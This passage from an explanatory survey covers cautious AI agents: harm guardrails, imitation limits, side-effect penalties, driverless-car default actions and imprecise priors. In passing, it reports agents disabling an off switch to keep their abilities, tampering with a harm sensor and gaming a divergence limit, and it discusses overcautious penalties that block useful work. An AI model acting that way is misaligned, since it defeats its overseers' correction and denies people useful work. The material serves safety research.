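The researchers then tested tasks in which the cautious action was less obvious. One task had no help action, but some digits brought a larger reward when right and a larger penalty when wrong. The cautious agents shifted towards the low-stakes digits on unfamiliar images. In another task, help was available only when a signal was on, and asking without the signal was the worst choice. The cautious agents asked often when the signal was on and never when it was off.

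In a simulated driving task, obstacles appeared only beside the road in training, but on the road in the test. Agents that ignored their uncertainty almost always drove at full speed, as they had in training. Cautious agents drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles. They could plan for a possible penalty because some of the networks had extended the penalty for hitting obstacles beside the road to obstacles on it.

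The help action worked for a related reason. Its reward was constant, so the networks all predicted about 0.25 for it on any image, but they disagreed about the other actions. With only 1% of the training data and some noise in the rewards, the networks didn't learn that help was reliable, and making the agent more pessimistic no longer led it to ask for help. With 10% of the data, pessimism had a stronger effect than with the full set.

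The agent's confidence in the help action on clothes is itself an extrapolation, because no training example showed the reward for asking for help when the picture is a boot. Here the networks' inductive bias produced the extrapolation the researchers wanted. In the first version of the paper, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2021) warned that whether worst-case planning produces cautious behaviour depends critically on the distribution that represents the uncertainty. The method also assumes that the effects of the agent's actions are known and only the rewards are uncertain. It evaluates each state separately, which limits it to small problems.

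### Blocking actions that a plausible theory calls harmful

A designer can add a guardrail that checks each action another system proposes, instead of making the whole agent pessimistic. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) explains the idea with a committee. Every member has a theory that fits the data, and one member is right, but nobody knows which. An action is safe if even the most worried member considers it safe, because the highest estimate of harm is always at least as high as the correct member's. A majority vote doesn't give this guarantee, since the correct member may be in the minority.

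Members whose theories are very implausible should not have a veto, so the guardrail needs a cut-off. It ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and everything above it. Suppose the theories about the pond say that crossing causes harm with these probabilities:

- **Firm ice**, with a posterior probability of 0.90, gives a 1% chance of harm.
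- **Slippery ice**, at 0.08, gives 5%.
- **Breaking ice**, at 0.02, gives 100%.

The average chance of harm is 3.3%, so a guardrail that uses the average and blocks anything above 10% lets the robot cross. With α at 0.05, the cautious guardrail drops "breaking ice", because 0.02 is less than 0.05 × 1. The highest remaining estimate is 5%, so the robot can still cross. With α at 0.01, the guardrail keeps "breaking ice" and blocks the robot.

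Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true chance of harm never exceeds the guardrail's estimate. This holds even if the world changes over time. As in Cohen and Hutter's theorem, the true theory's prior must be above zero, and the designer needs to know roughly how large it is. If the prior is 1% and δ is 5%, α must be below 0.0005.

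A simpler rule applies to data drawn independently from one unchanging source. It uses the harm estimate from the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and harm. For the pond, the products are 0.009, 0.004 and 0.02, so the rule uses the estimate from "breaking ice" and blocks the crossing. Once there are enough data, the true chance of harm is guaranteed not to exceed this estimate. But the proof assumes that any two theories make different predictions about the data. The three theories about ice make the same predictions about autumn, so the guarantee doesn't cover this case.

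The rule with α does allow such theories. Bengio and colleagues consider one theory that predicts when harm occurs and another that predicts when a sensor records it. As long as the sensor works, no data can distinguish them. A small enough α will probably keep both. The guardrail can then reject an agent's first attempt to tamper with the sensor, provided the correct theory counts tampering as harm.

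They tested these guardrails on a simulated game in which an agent repeatedly chose among ten actions, and a reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game. The agent started with a uniform prior over 1,024 possible reward rules, including the true one. With α near 1, the guardrail rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. With α near 0, it blocked almost everything, so explosions were few and rewards were low. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. To get 95% confidence from the theorem in this game, α would have to be below about 0.00005, which is so low that the guardrail would block almost everything. The theorem's requirement is stricter than necessary, though. In a separate test, the risk estimates were high enough much more often than the theorem guarantees, although with a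 large α they were usually too low for the most dangerous actions.

Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, because a simple theory that wrongly predicts harm from a harmless action may fit any amount of data. They also list the risk that an agent could learn to exploit errors in a neural network that estimates the harm. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum critique, asks whether anyone can enforce the theorem's conditions without assuming what the theorem is supposed to establish. For the condition on the true theory's prior, the answer seems to be no. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio suggests halving a theory's prior for each extra bit in its description. If the true theory takes 1,000 bits to describe, its prior is about 10⁻³⁰¹. Data can raise that probability before the guardrail starts operating, but only if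 the true theory is among those being considered.

The idea is now part of a larger plan for a "Scientist AI", a system that predicts and explains but has no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes using this system to reject another AI's action when the estimated probability of harm exceeds a limit. The Scientist AI should also refuse questions that start from a nearly impossible premise, because probabilities based on such a premise are unreliable.

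In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), people describe the harmful event in ordinary language, and the posterior covers several interpretations of their description. The guardrail withholds an answer if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm by α or more compared with staying silent. Here α is a new threshold, and the log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of harm to the probability of no harm. On this scale, going from one in a million to two in a million counts about the same as going from 1% to 2%. The paper notes that silence can also carry risks, which require a separate analysis, and that an agent needs a conservative default action for when the guardrail rejects its plan. LawZero, the organization developing the Scientist AI, says that the paper's formal argument addresses the risk of the predictor developing hidden goals. The argument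 does not by itself cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes, such as one caused by a wrong prior about ice.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Another form of caution limits how far an agent can move from a policy people already trust, without using world-models. The penalty in RLHF does this for language models. The usual measure is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*. For a single choice, it is the average of log(*p* / *q*) over the agent's actions, where *p* is the probability the agent gives an action and *q* is the probability under the trusted policy. If the trusted policy would never take an action, *q* is zero, and the divergence is infinite if the agent gives that action any probability, so any finite limit rules it out.

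In practice, the trusted policy is usually a model trained to imitate people, rather than the people themselves. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this substitution can remove the protection.

Suppose a careful driver would never cross a frozen pond, and a robot has learned to imitate this driver from autumn recordings. The robot assigns probability 0.90 to a model in which the driver never crosses ice, 0.08 to one in which the driver crosses half the time, and 0.02 to one in which the driver always crosses. A Bayesian imitator averages these models and crosses with probability 0.08 × 0.5 + 0.02 = 6%. By the usual standard, it imitates the driver well, since the divergence from the driver to the imitator is only 0.06. But a robot that always crosses has a divergence of only log(1/0.06), or 2.8, from the imitator, even though its divergence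 from the driver is infinite. Keeping a robot close to the imitator therefore doesn't ensure that it stays close to the driver.

The 6% comes from the prior, since the recordings have no ice. An open-minded imitator has to give some probability to actions the person would never take, because it doesn't know enough to rule them out. An agent seeking reward can then choose exactly those actions.

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem generalizes this. They use an idealized imitator that considers every computable model of the person and halves the prior for each extra bit of program length. For any such model, there is another that behaves identically until some event *E* and then pursues high reward. If describing the switch takes, say, 20 extra bits, the second model starts with at least about a millionth of the first one's probability, and the data can't lower that ratio if *E* has never happened.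 However safe the person was, an agent can therefore wait for *E* and then pursue reward for the rest of its life with a total divergence of at most 20 bits, or about 14 in the natural-log units used above.

The doom model's proof uses the same reasoning, but with the opposite effect. In both cases, a hypothesis that only an unprecedented event could test keeps its share of the prior. The pessimistic agent treats that hypothesis as a reason to hold back, while an agent that stays close to an imitator can treat it as permission to act.

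More data help very little. As data accumulate, more of the simple events have already happened, so the simplest event that hasn't yet happened takes more bits to describe. But its complexity grows more slowly than even the logarithm of the logarithm of the amount of data. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

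They also looked for the effect in a real language model, Mixtral. One copy played a student. Another copy, playing a teacher, was trained with a reward for getting positive-sounding replies from the student. Its total divergence from the original Mixtral over a whole conversation was limited to either 10 or 20. The trained agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and the scoring model rated this as neutral, which gave the agent a reliable reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few silent turns, and further silence added almost none. Longer conversations with the same limit were at least as silent.

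A limit of 10 allows behaviour that the original model would produce roughly once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers in the training data repeatedly answered a student with silence. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the original model's over those of the agent with a limit of 20 in 89% of cases, and over those of the agent with a limit of 10 in 85%. The experiment supports the claim that a reward-seeking agent can steer an imitator into simple, inhuman behaviour. But that behaviour was rude rather than catastrophic, and the experiment didn't test whether the most rewarding policies are generally simple.

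The proposed fix is a pessimistic imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). It keeps the most plausible models of the person, using the same α rule as the harm guardrail, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks for help. In the pond example, if the robot keeps the two most probable models, crossing gets a probability of 0 and going round gets 0.5, so it asks for help half the time. If it keeps all three, both actions get 0 and it always asks.

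If the kept models include the true one, the pessimistic imitator gives no action more probability than the real person would. An agent that stays close to the imitator is then at least as close to the person. As before, α must be smaller than the true model's prior probability, and smaller still for high confidence. The probability of asking falls towards zero over time.

Nobody has a practical version for language models. Cohen and colleagues think an ensemble of networks might be progress, but they are reluctant to endorse one where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour limits how far an agent can surpass it. The agent also needs a mentor who is available when it asks for help. If nobody were on call on a winter night, the robot would stop at the edge of the pond, which is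 safe if it is delivering a parcel but might not be if it is delivering medicine.

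## When stopping is not safe

The robot with the medicine stops at the pond because it cannot tell whether crossing is safe and nobody is there to ask. Designers of cautious systems have to choose a *default action* for such situations, usually stopping, waiting or handing control to a person. Any of these would be acceptable for a robot delivering a parcel on a quiet path. But on public roads, cautious defaults have caused harm both when they moved a car and when they kept it still.

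### Two driverless-car incidents

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw them into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over the pedestrian and stopped. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), it then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, travelling about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, gives the same account in its *Consent Order*, under which Cruise paid $1.5 million after leaving the dragging out of its first two crash reports.

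Pulling over was meant to be the careful choice. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), after a collision the car would in many cases pull over out of traffic and in others stay where it was, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Here the software misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. It recalled all 950 copies of the software and wrote an update that would have kept the car still.

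Two years later, driverless cars caused problems by staying still. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. The city's transportation authority, the SFCTA, reported that more than 1,500 driverless Waymo taxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City officials used Waymo's data to count nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

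The cars did have a rule to treat junctions with dark traffic lights as four-way stops. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But as a precaution from the company's early days, a car would sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm its choice. The power cut produced so many of these requests at once that a backlog formed.

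Remote help works well when cars need it one at a time, but a new situation can make a whole fleet need it at once, and the backlog can then grow very fast. Suppose remote workers can answer 10 requests a minute and usually receive 5. If a power cut raises the number of requests to 50 a minute, the queue grows by 40 a minute. After half an hour, 1,200 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait two hours.

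Waymo has since changed the system so that it can notify every car of a regional outage, and the cars can then cross dark junctions without waiting for confirmation. Cruise's repair did the opposite, making its cars stay still in a case where they used to move, so no single default would have been right in both incidents.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, argues that the industry's standard definition of a safe fallback, the "minimal risk condition", needs a minimum requirement. He thinks a car has arguably not reached a safe state if it merely pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not. He also points out that a power cut could take down wireless networks, and then no car could get help, however many people were on duty.

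These incidents illustrate the problem of choosing a default action, which a robot that infers its reward correctly also faces. They do not test reward inference, because both companies' cars are engineered driving systems, not planners with a posterior over rewards.

### Worst cases need a reference point

"Inverse Reward Design" describes in its appendix a mathematical version of the problem that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues encountered. Suppose the delivery robot knows that the ice on the pond is thick but slippery, and that it will lose 1 point for each of the 10 metres it crosses. Waiting until morning would take 8 hours. The robot has only ever carried parcels, so it has learned little about how bad an hour's delay is when the load is medicine. It has drawn two possible reward functions from its posterior.

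| Sampled reward | Crossing now | Waiting 8 hours | Advantage of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay costs 0.5 an hour | −10 | −4 | −6 |
| Delay costs 5 an hour | −10 | −40 | +30 |

The worst case is −10 for crossing and −40 for waiting, so a worst-case planner crosses.

If a programmer rewrites the features so that waiting has a value of zero on all of them, crossing counts as 10 metres of ice and minus 8 hours of delay. Crossing then scores −6 under one reward and +30 under the other, while waiting scores 0 under both. The worst case for crossing is now lower than the worst case for waiting, so the same planner waits, even though the difference between the two options' scores is unchanged under each reward.

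An option whose features are all zero scores 0 under every reward. A worst-case planner prefers an alternative only if it scores above 0 under every sampled reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this clearly undesirable, because the zero point of a feature is usually arbitrary. The zero point doesn't affect an expected-value planner's choice. If the two rewards are equally likely, crossing is 12 points better on average under either encoding.

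A worst-case planner therefore has to measure each option against some reference, and the researchers tried three. The first was the robot's initial state, which makes the robot stay where it is when the rewards conflict strongly. The second was the average feature totals from training, which makes the robot try to reproduce what it did there. The third was the logarithm of the sum of exp(*w*·φ) over all possible routes, which measures how much reward was available across them. With this reference, an option scores well if it compares well with the alternatives under every reward.

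The table applies each reference to the medicine example, assuming that a typical training trip had no ice and an hour's delay.

| Reference point | Worst case for crossing | Worst case for waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state (waiting) | −6 | 0 | Wait |
| Typical training trip | −9.5 | −35 | Cross |
| All available options | −6 | −30 | Cross |

With two options this far apart, the logarithm almost equals the better option's score, so the last row is nearly the same as minimizing the largest regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used that rule to train their maze agents.

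In Lavaland, the training reference did best, though the appendix shows this only as a bar chart. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the training and test maps being similar, so the robot could usually find a route like those it already knew. They expected the right reference to depend on the situation. That is a problem for a robot in a situation nobody foresaw, where there may be no familiar route.

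### When every option is uncertain

The less the robot knows about the reward, the more the reference point matters. Suppose each weight could be anything from −*c* to *c*. In the worst case, every weight takes whichever extreme hurts most, so an option's worst-case score is

−*c* × (sum over features of |option's value − reference value|).

The planner will pick the option closest to the reference. Nothing else about the options matters, including which of them gets the medicine delivered.

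Even the choice of units can determine whether the robot crosses or waits. Crossing differs from the typical training trip by 10 metres of ice and 1 hour, a distance of 11. Waiting differs by 7 hours, a distance of 7, so the robot waits. If the programmer had recorded delay in minutes and kept the same limits on the weights, the distances would be 70 for crossing and 420 for waiting, and the robot would cross.

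A designer could drop the reference point and let the robot prefer one option to another only if the first is better under every reward in the set. But the set also contains the negative of each reward, which reverses every preference, so neither crossing nor waiting can be better than the other under all of them. The robot then has no ranking at all, and so no reason to stop either. It will do whatever its software does when the planner returns no answer.

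### Penalties for side effects

Another way to build in caution is to subtract points for changing the world. At each step the agent receives

task reward − β × (deviation of the current state from a baseline state),

where β is the strength of the penalty. The worst-case formula above already has this form, with distance between features as the deviation.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) measures deviation from a baseline by which states the agent can no longer reach. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent could still return to the baseline, gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase or a hundred. *Relative reachability* is the average loss of access across all states. If pushing a box into a corner puts 40 of 100 states permanently out of reach and pushing it aside puts 10 out of reach, the penalties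 are 0.4 and 0.1.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced *attainable utility preservation*, which uses a set of extra reward functions instead of states. The penalty is the total change, up or down, in how well the agent could do on each of them. The idea is that an action that greatly affects many arbitrary goals probably also affects the goal people actually have.

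Both methods need a baseline, and simple baselines can fail. Suppose a conveyor belt is carrying a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, eating the sushi would count as damage, so the agent takes the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*.

The baseline could instead be the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. The agent is then not penalized when the sushi is eaten. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would be broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to avoid the penalty, which is known as *offsetting*.

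*Stepwise inaction* compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. The agent is penalized for the rescue once, when it earns the reward, so it has no reason to undo it. The comparison has to include later effects, because a vase the agent has just put on the belt has not broken yet.

Krakovna and colleagues tested these choices in small grids, scoring behaviour from 0 (undesired) to 1 (desired). These are the results for the version of relative reachability that also counts the time needed to reach a state.

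| Test | No penalty | Starting state | Inaction from the start | Inaction at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the sushi alone | 0.8 | 0 | near 1 | near 1 |
| Rescue the vase and leave it safe | 0.98 | high | 0 | high |
| Keep the box out of the corner | 0 | near 1 | near 1 | near 1 |

In two of the three tests, a penalty with a badly chosen baseline did far worse than no penalty. The results also somewhat overstate how well the penalties work, because the researchers picked the β for each test that gave the best score on the designer's true preferences. A designer can't do this for a situation nobody has imagined.

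Turner and colleagues ran five similar tests. Attainable utility preservation with stepwise inaction passed them all. The version that compared with the starting state failed two, and the version that compared with inaction from the start failed only the vase test. The extra reward functions were random, and in one test five were enough to prevent the side effect. This is encouraging for unforeseen situations, because nobody had to guess what people would care about.

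One of the five tests involved an off switch. An agent penalized only for losing abilities will disable the switch, because staying on leaves it with more abilities than being shut down would. An agent also penalized for gaining abilities left the switch alone. But Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing gains can hinder changes that people want.

### What counts as doing nothing

With a stepwise inaction baseline, doing nothing always has a penalty of zero. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) gives this as a reason for adopting the baseline. It is a serious flaw for a Waymo car in the path of an ambulance, because the car receives no penalty for staying where it is and may receive one for moving out of the way.

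Krakovna and colleagues describe the opposite failure with a car on a winding road. If the agent stops steering, the car crashes, so the baseline at every moment is a wreck. The agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee over the seats, because that adds no damage to a wrecked car. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but they say this kind of baseline is hard to define for tasks in general.

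Turner and colleagues point out that each baseline assumes something about how the world comes to suit people. The starting-state baseline assumes the world is already well arranged, and inaction from the start assumes it will go well if left alone. Stepwise inaction assumes people and natural processes keep adjusting to what the agent has done. These are prior beliefs about what people value, and like the ice weight, they can be wrong in a place the designer never considered.

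*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines an outcome as harmful if it is worse than what would have happened had nobody deployed the agent. To measure how harmful, it adds a second reference value, the value of a simple course of events unrelated to human preferences. If the world without the agent is worth 100 and the unrelated course of events is worth 0, an agent that leaves the world at 99 has done minor damage, while one that leaves it at 20 has undone 80% of what made the world good for people.

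This baseline classifies the blocked ambulance correctly. If Waymo had put no cars on the road that day, the ambulance would have got through, so the stalled car did harm by standing still. The definition helps people judge an outcome, but a car already in the junction can't choose never to have been there, so it still needs a rule for what to do next.

### Tests since 2025

Most evidence about side-effect penalties still comes from small gridworlds. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) points out that the usual measures of side effects require an agent to observe the full state of its environment, which advanced agents in open-ended settings cannot do.

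*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to language-model agents. Several overseers, which can be weaker models or simple checks, score each action the agent proposes. The action's penalty grows with the difference between its scores and those of a designated cautious action, such as doing nothing or deferring to someone. A controller strengthens the penalty after a bad outcome and relaxes it after good ones.

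The researchers tested this on code editing, with a deliberately misaligned agent stronger than its overseers, and on text-based games that offer chances to behave unethically. In both cases, the rate of bad outcomes stayed close to a target they had set in advance. In the games, ethical violations fell substantially while the agent kept most of its reward.

The guarantee holds for any sequence of situations, including unfamiliar ones, but only if enough conservatism eventually eliminates harm, which means the cautious action has to be safe. When stopping causes the harm, the controller adjusts in the wrong direction. A car that blocked an ambulance by stopping would register a bad outcome, become more conservative and stop more readily the next time.

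### The value and cost of caution

Caution helps a lot when a safe and reversible default exists. It kept the Lavaland robot out of terrain its designer had forgotten, and it lets a pessimistic agent leave an unprecedented action to its mentor. In the original pond example, a designer who doesn't know whether the ice is harmful can easily justify losing 5 points by going round.

The calculation changes when the default also loses points. In that example, crossing gained 5 points, harmful ice lost 100, and the break-even probability of harm was 5%. Suppose there is no way round, and waiting with the medicine loses 36 points. Crossing is then better whenever the probability of harm is below (5 + 36) / 100, or 41%. At a probability of 10%, a robot that assumes waiting loses nothing will wait, and on average it will do 31 points worse than if it had crossed.

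Caution also means missed benefits, such as the pot of gold that a lava-avoiding robot would pass up. Turner and colleagues found that a strong enough penalty stops an agent from working altogether. In their grids, reaching the goal earned 1 point and ended the episode, after which the agent could earn nothing on any of the extra rewards. The penalty for reaching the goal was therefore everything the agent could have earned on those rewards by doing nothing. After rescaling, this penalty equaled λ, which sets the penalty's strength, so reaching the goal was worth 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, the agent never went to the goal.

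A strong impact penalty can block rescues for a similar reason. Pulling a drowning child out of the pond changes the future far more than standing on the bank does, and a penalty that counts changes in both directions counts that difference as impact. The task reward can outweigh the penalty, but only if the designer thought to reward rescues.

These drawbacks put pressure on designers to weaken the caution or switch it off. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a strong penalty and lowering it until the agent does something useful. This is sensible in a test grid, where a person can see side effects begin to appear. Once an agent is deployed, people see the missed benefits and blocked streets every day, while the disaster that the caution prevents may never have happened, so the evidence they see will mostly favour less caution.

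Waymo's update removed a human check that had caused a traffic jam. The change was probably right for power cuts, which engineers can now recognize and plan for, but it does not help with events they haven't listed. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the city's mayor asked California in July 2026 for new rules on driverless cars during major events and emergencies, after Waymo cars were part of another gridlock during the Fourth of July celebrations.

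## Infra-Bayesian agents and sets of priors

A designer who can't say whether the probability of harmful ice is 4% or 10% could give the robot a set of priors instead of choosing one. The robot can then look for an action that does well enough under every prior in the set. Philosophers and economists have studied this idea for decades, and a theory called *infra-Bayesianism* applies it to agents that learn in a world too complicated for them to model.

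### Why some writers refuse to pick one prior

Suppose one coin has landed heads in half of several hundred tosses. A second coin may be bent, and nobody has ever tossed it. A Bayesian with no other information would give heads a probability of 50% for both coins. That number leaves out how much evidence supports it, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) calls the *weight* of the evidence. Similarly, a 10% probability of harmful ice could come from years of records or from a guess.

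For a Bayesian, the difference between the coins shows up later, because one more toss will barely change the 50% for the first coin but could change it a lot for the second. The difference doesn't affect the next decision, since an expected-value planner will pay the same for a bet on either coin.

Daniel Ellsberg argued that most people don't bet as if they had a single prior. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) describes a version of his example with two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 balls in an unknown mix. For either urn, people usually value a $100 bet on red and a $100 bet on black equally, but they value both bets less for the second urn. No single prior can explain this, because the probabilities of red and black add up to 100%, so the two bets on any urn must be worth $100 together. Some economists think people just suspect that whoever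 offers the bet has rigged it.

A flat prior doesn't solve the problem, because the probabilities it gives depend on how the designer describes the situation. Suppose the robot will take between 1 and 10 seconds to cross a 10-metre patch. A flat prior on the time gives a 50% probability that the robot takes less than 5.5 seconds. But the robot's speed is then between 1 and 10 metres a second, and a flat prior on the speed gives a 91% probability for the same event.

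Sometimes no exact probability seems right. The philosopher Adam Elga imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Elga asks how confident we should be that the next item will be toothpaste.

### Credal sets and the maximin rule

A *credal set* is a closed, convex set of probability distributions, used instead of a single distribution to represent belief. "Closed" means that the set includes its boundary, and "convex" means that it includes every mixture of its members. A credal set is like a committee in which each member has an exact prior.

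Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) gave the standard decision rule in *Maxmin expected utility*. For each action, the planner finds the lowest expected value under any distribution in the set, then picks the action whose lowest value is highest. If the probability of red in the second urn is between 40% and 60%, a $100 bet on either colour is worth $40. Adding mixtures to the set never changes the decision, because an action's value under a mixture lies between its values under the distributions being mixed.

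In the original pond example, the shortcut is worth 5 − 100 × (probability of harm), and going round is worth 0.

| Probability that ice is harmful | Value of the shortcut | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 4% | +1 | Cross |
| 0 to 4% | +1 to +5 | Cross |
| 4% to 10% | −5 to +1 | Go round |
| 1% to 30% | −25 to +4 | Go round |
| 0 to 100% | −95 to +5 | Go round |

The robot crosses if the upper bound is below 5%, whatever the lower bound is. The designer therefore has to choose bounds instead of a prior, and the autumn data don't help with that choice either. If the set includes the priors of two designers who disagree, as in the third row, the robot decides as the more worried designer would.

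The first and last rows are the planners from earlier sections. The rule is expected-value planning when the set contains one distribution, and worst-case planning over the possible rewards when it contains every distribution. The sets in between let a robot accept a small risk without committing to an exact probability for it. When the robot was carrying medicine, waiting lost 36 points. Crossing would be worth −25 even with a 30% probability of harm, so a robot with the range of 1% to 30% would cross.

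Maximin can also favour tossing a coin, which never helps an expected-value planner. Suppose exactly one of two bridges is closed and the robot has no idea which. If it simply picks a bridge, that bridge is certain to be closed under the worst prior for that choice. If it tosses a fair coin, it has a 50% chance of picking the open bridge under every prior.

### Many priors only where the data are silent

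A robot can use an ordinary prior, which training will correct, for mud and a set of priors for ice. Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021) do this for economists' partially identified models in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*. In the notation of the worked example, they keep a single prior P(*m*) for the weights that affect the likelihood. They replace the conditional prior P(*u* | *m*), which no data can revise, with the set of all distributions that the model's restrictions allow.

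The output is then a range of posterior averages. *SVARs with breaks* (2024) summarizes two guarantees. With enough data, the range converges to the smallest interval that contains the identified set, and the method's version of a credible set covers the identified set at its stated rate. For the ice weight, the range would run from −10 to 0, whereas the ordinary 95% credible set of the robot with the 4% prior contained only 0.

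The method is more informative when the data settle part of a question. Suppose every muddy stretch in training was unlit. After training, the robot assigns 90% probability to losing 4 points a metre from mud and darkness together, and 10% to losing 2. If neither can be beneficial, mud alone loses between nothing and the full amount. On a muddy path with street lamps, the worst case is that mud causes the whole loss, so the expected worst-case loss is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.8 points a metre.

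For this class of priors, that average of the worst cases always equals the worst average that any allowed prior gives, so a computer can find the worst case for each sample from the posterior and average the results. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) uses this to choose economic policies without depending on the unrevisable prior.

The unrevisable part can matter a great deal in practice. According to *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026), economists applied the method to some kinds of published model and found that much of the apparent information in the ordinary posterior came from the conditional prior.

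But allowing every prior can throw away knowledge. If the designer knows that the pond has been frozen hard for weeks, a range of 0 to 100% for the probability of harmful ice is too wide, and a robot that uses it will never take the shortcut. *Estimation Under Ambiguity* argues that a single prior and complete ambiguity can both misrepresent what a researcher knows, so it proposes a set around a starting prior. The designer then has to choose the size of the set.

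### Learning that widens the range

Evidence can make a credal set less precise. The philosopher Roger White gives an example that also works with the pond. Someone who knows whether the ice is safe paints over the markings on a fair coin, then writes the true statement, "safe" or "unsafe", on the heads side and the false one on the tails side. They toss the coin, and the robot sees "safe" facing up.

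The coin has landed heads if and only if the ice is safe. If the robot's probability that the ice is safe was *q*, its probability of heads changes from 50% to *q*. If *q* ranges from 0 to 100%, the robot's probability of heads widens from exactly 50% to that same range. If "unsafe" had landed facing up, the probability would have been 1 − *q*, which also ranges from 0 to 100%. This widening is called *dilation*.

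White objects that starting with 50% seems irrational, because the robot knows in advance what its range will be. One reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that every member of the committee responds correctly. The word on the coin is evidence about heads for any member whose *q* is not 50%. The robot's beliefs after seeing "safe" also differ from its beliefs after seeing "unsafe", even though the ranges match, because the priors that make heads likely in one case make it unlikely in the other.

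These replies defend the beliefs, but a maximin planner can still end up worse off. Suppose the robot can exchange 4 points for a ticket that pays 10 if the coin landed heads. Before it sees the coin, the ticket is worth 5 under every prior, so the robot plans to buy it. Once it has seen either side, the ticket's worst-case value is 0, so it keeps the 4 points. The robot would do better not to look. An ordinary Bayesian who maximizes expected value never has a reason to refuse free information.

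Elga's objection concerns two bets on a coin of unknown bias. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a gain of 5, but each alone has a worst case of −10, so a planner that considers them separately refuses both. A planner that treats the two bets as a single plan takes both, and Elga has acknowledged that some decision rules for credal sets forbid refusing both. This objection is easier to answer than the ticket problem, which planning ahead doesn't solve because the robot makes the right plan and then abandons it.

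### Ignorance that cannot learn

An agent with a credal set can learn from relevant evidence. Suppose the robot with the range of 1% to 30% asks someone who is right about ice 90% of the time, and they tell it to cross. Applying Bayes' rule to each prior lowers the range to between 0.1% and 4.5%. The worst-case value of the shortcut is now about +0.5, so the robot crosses.

If the range had been 0 to 100%, the same answer would have left it unchanged, because a prior of 0 stays at 0 and a prior of 100% stays at 100%, whatever the evidence. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*. Peter Walley, who wrote the standard book on these models, accepted it as a consequence of claiming complete ignorance. A slightly narrower range can change quickly. If it started at 0.1% to 99.9%, five independent answers telling the robot to cross would bring the upper bound below 5%.

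Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* that even a range that excludes 0 and 100% won't change if the priors at its ends ignore the evidence. If one member of the committee puts harm at 30% and considers people's answers about ice worthless, the upper bound will stay at 30% however many people the robot asks. And if every member treats mud and ice as unrelated, a million observations of mud will leave the whole range at 1% to 30%.

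One proposed repair, *Alpha Cut*, removes any distribution that gave the evidence a probability less than α times the highest probability given by any distribution in the set. This can narrow the range too much. With α at 0.75 and a starting range of 0 to 100%, a single warning from the person who is right 90% of the time would remove every prior below 72% and raise the lower bound to 96%. Alpha Cut also wouldn't narrow the range for ice during the autumn training, since observations of mud can't distinguish between those priors.

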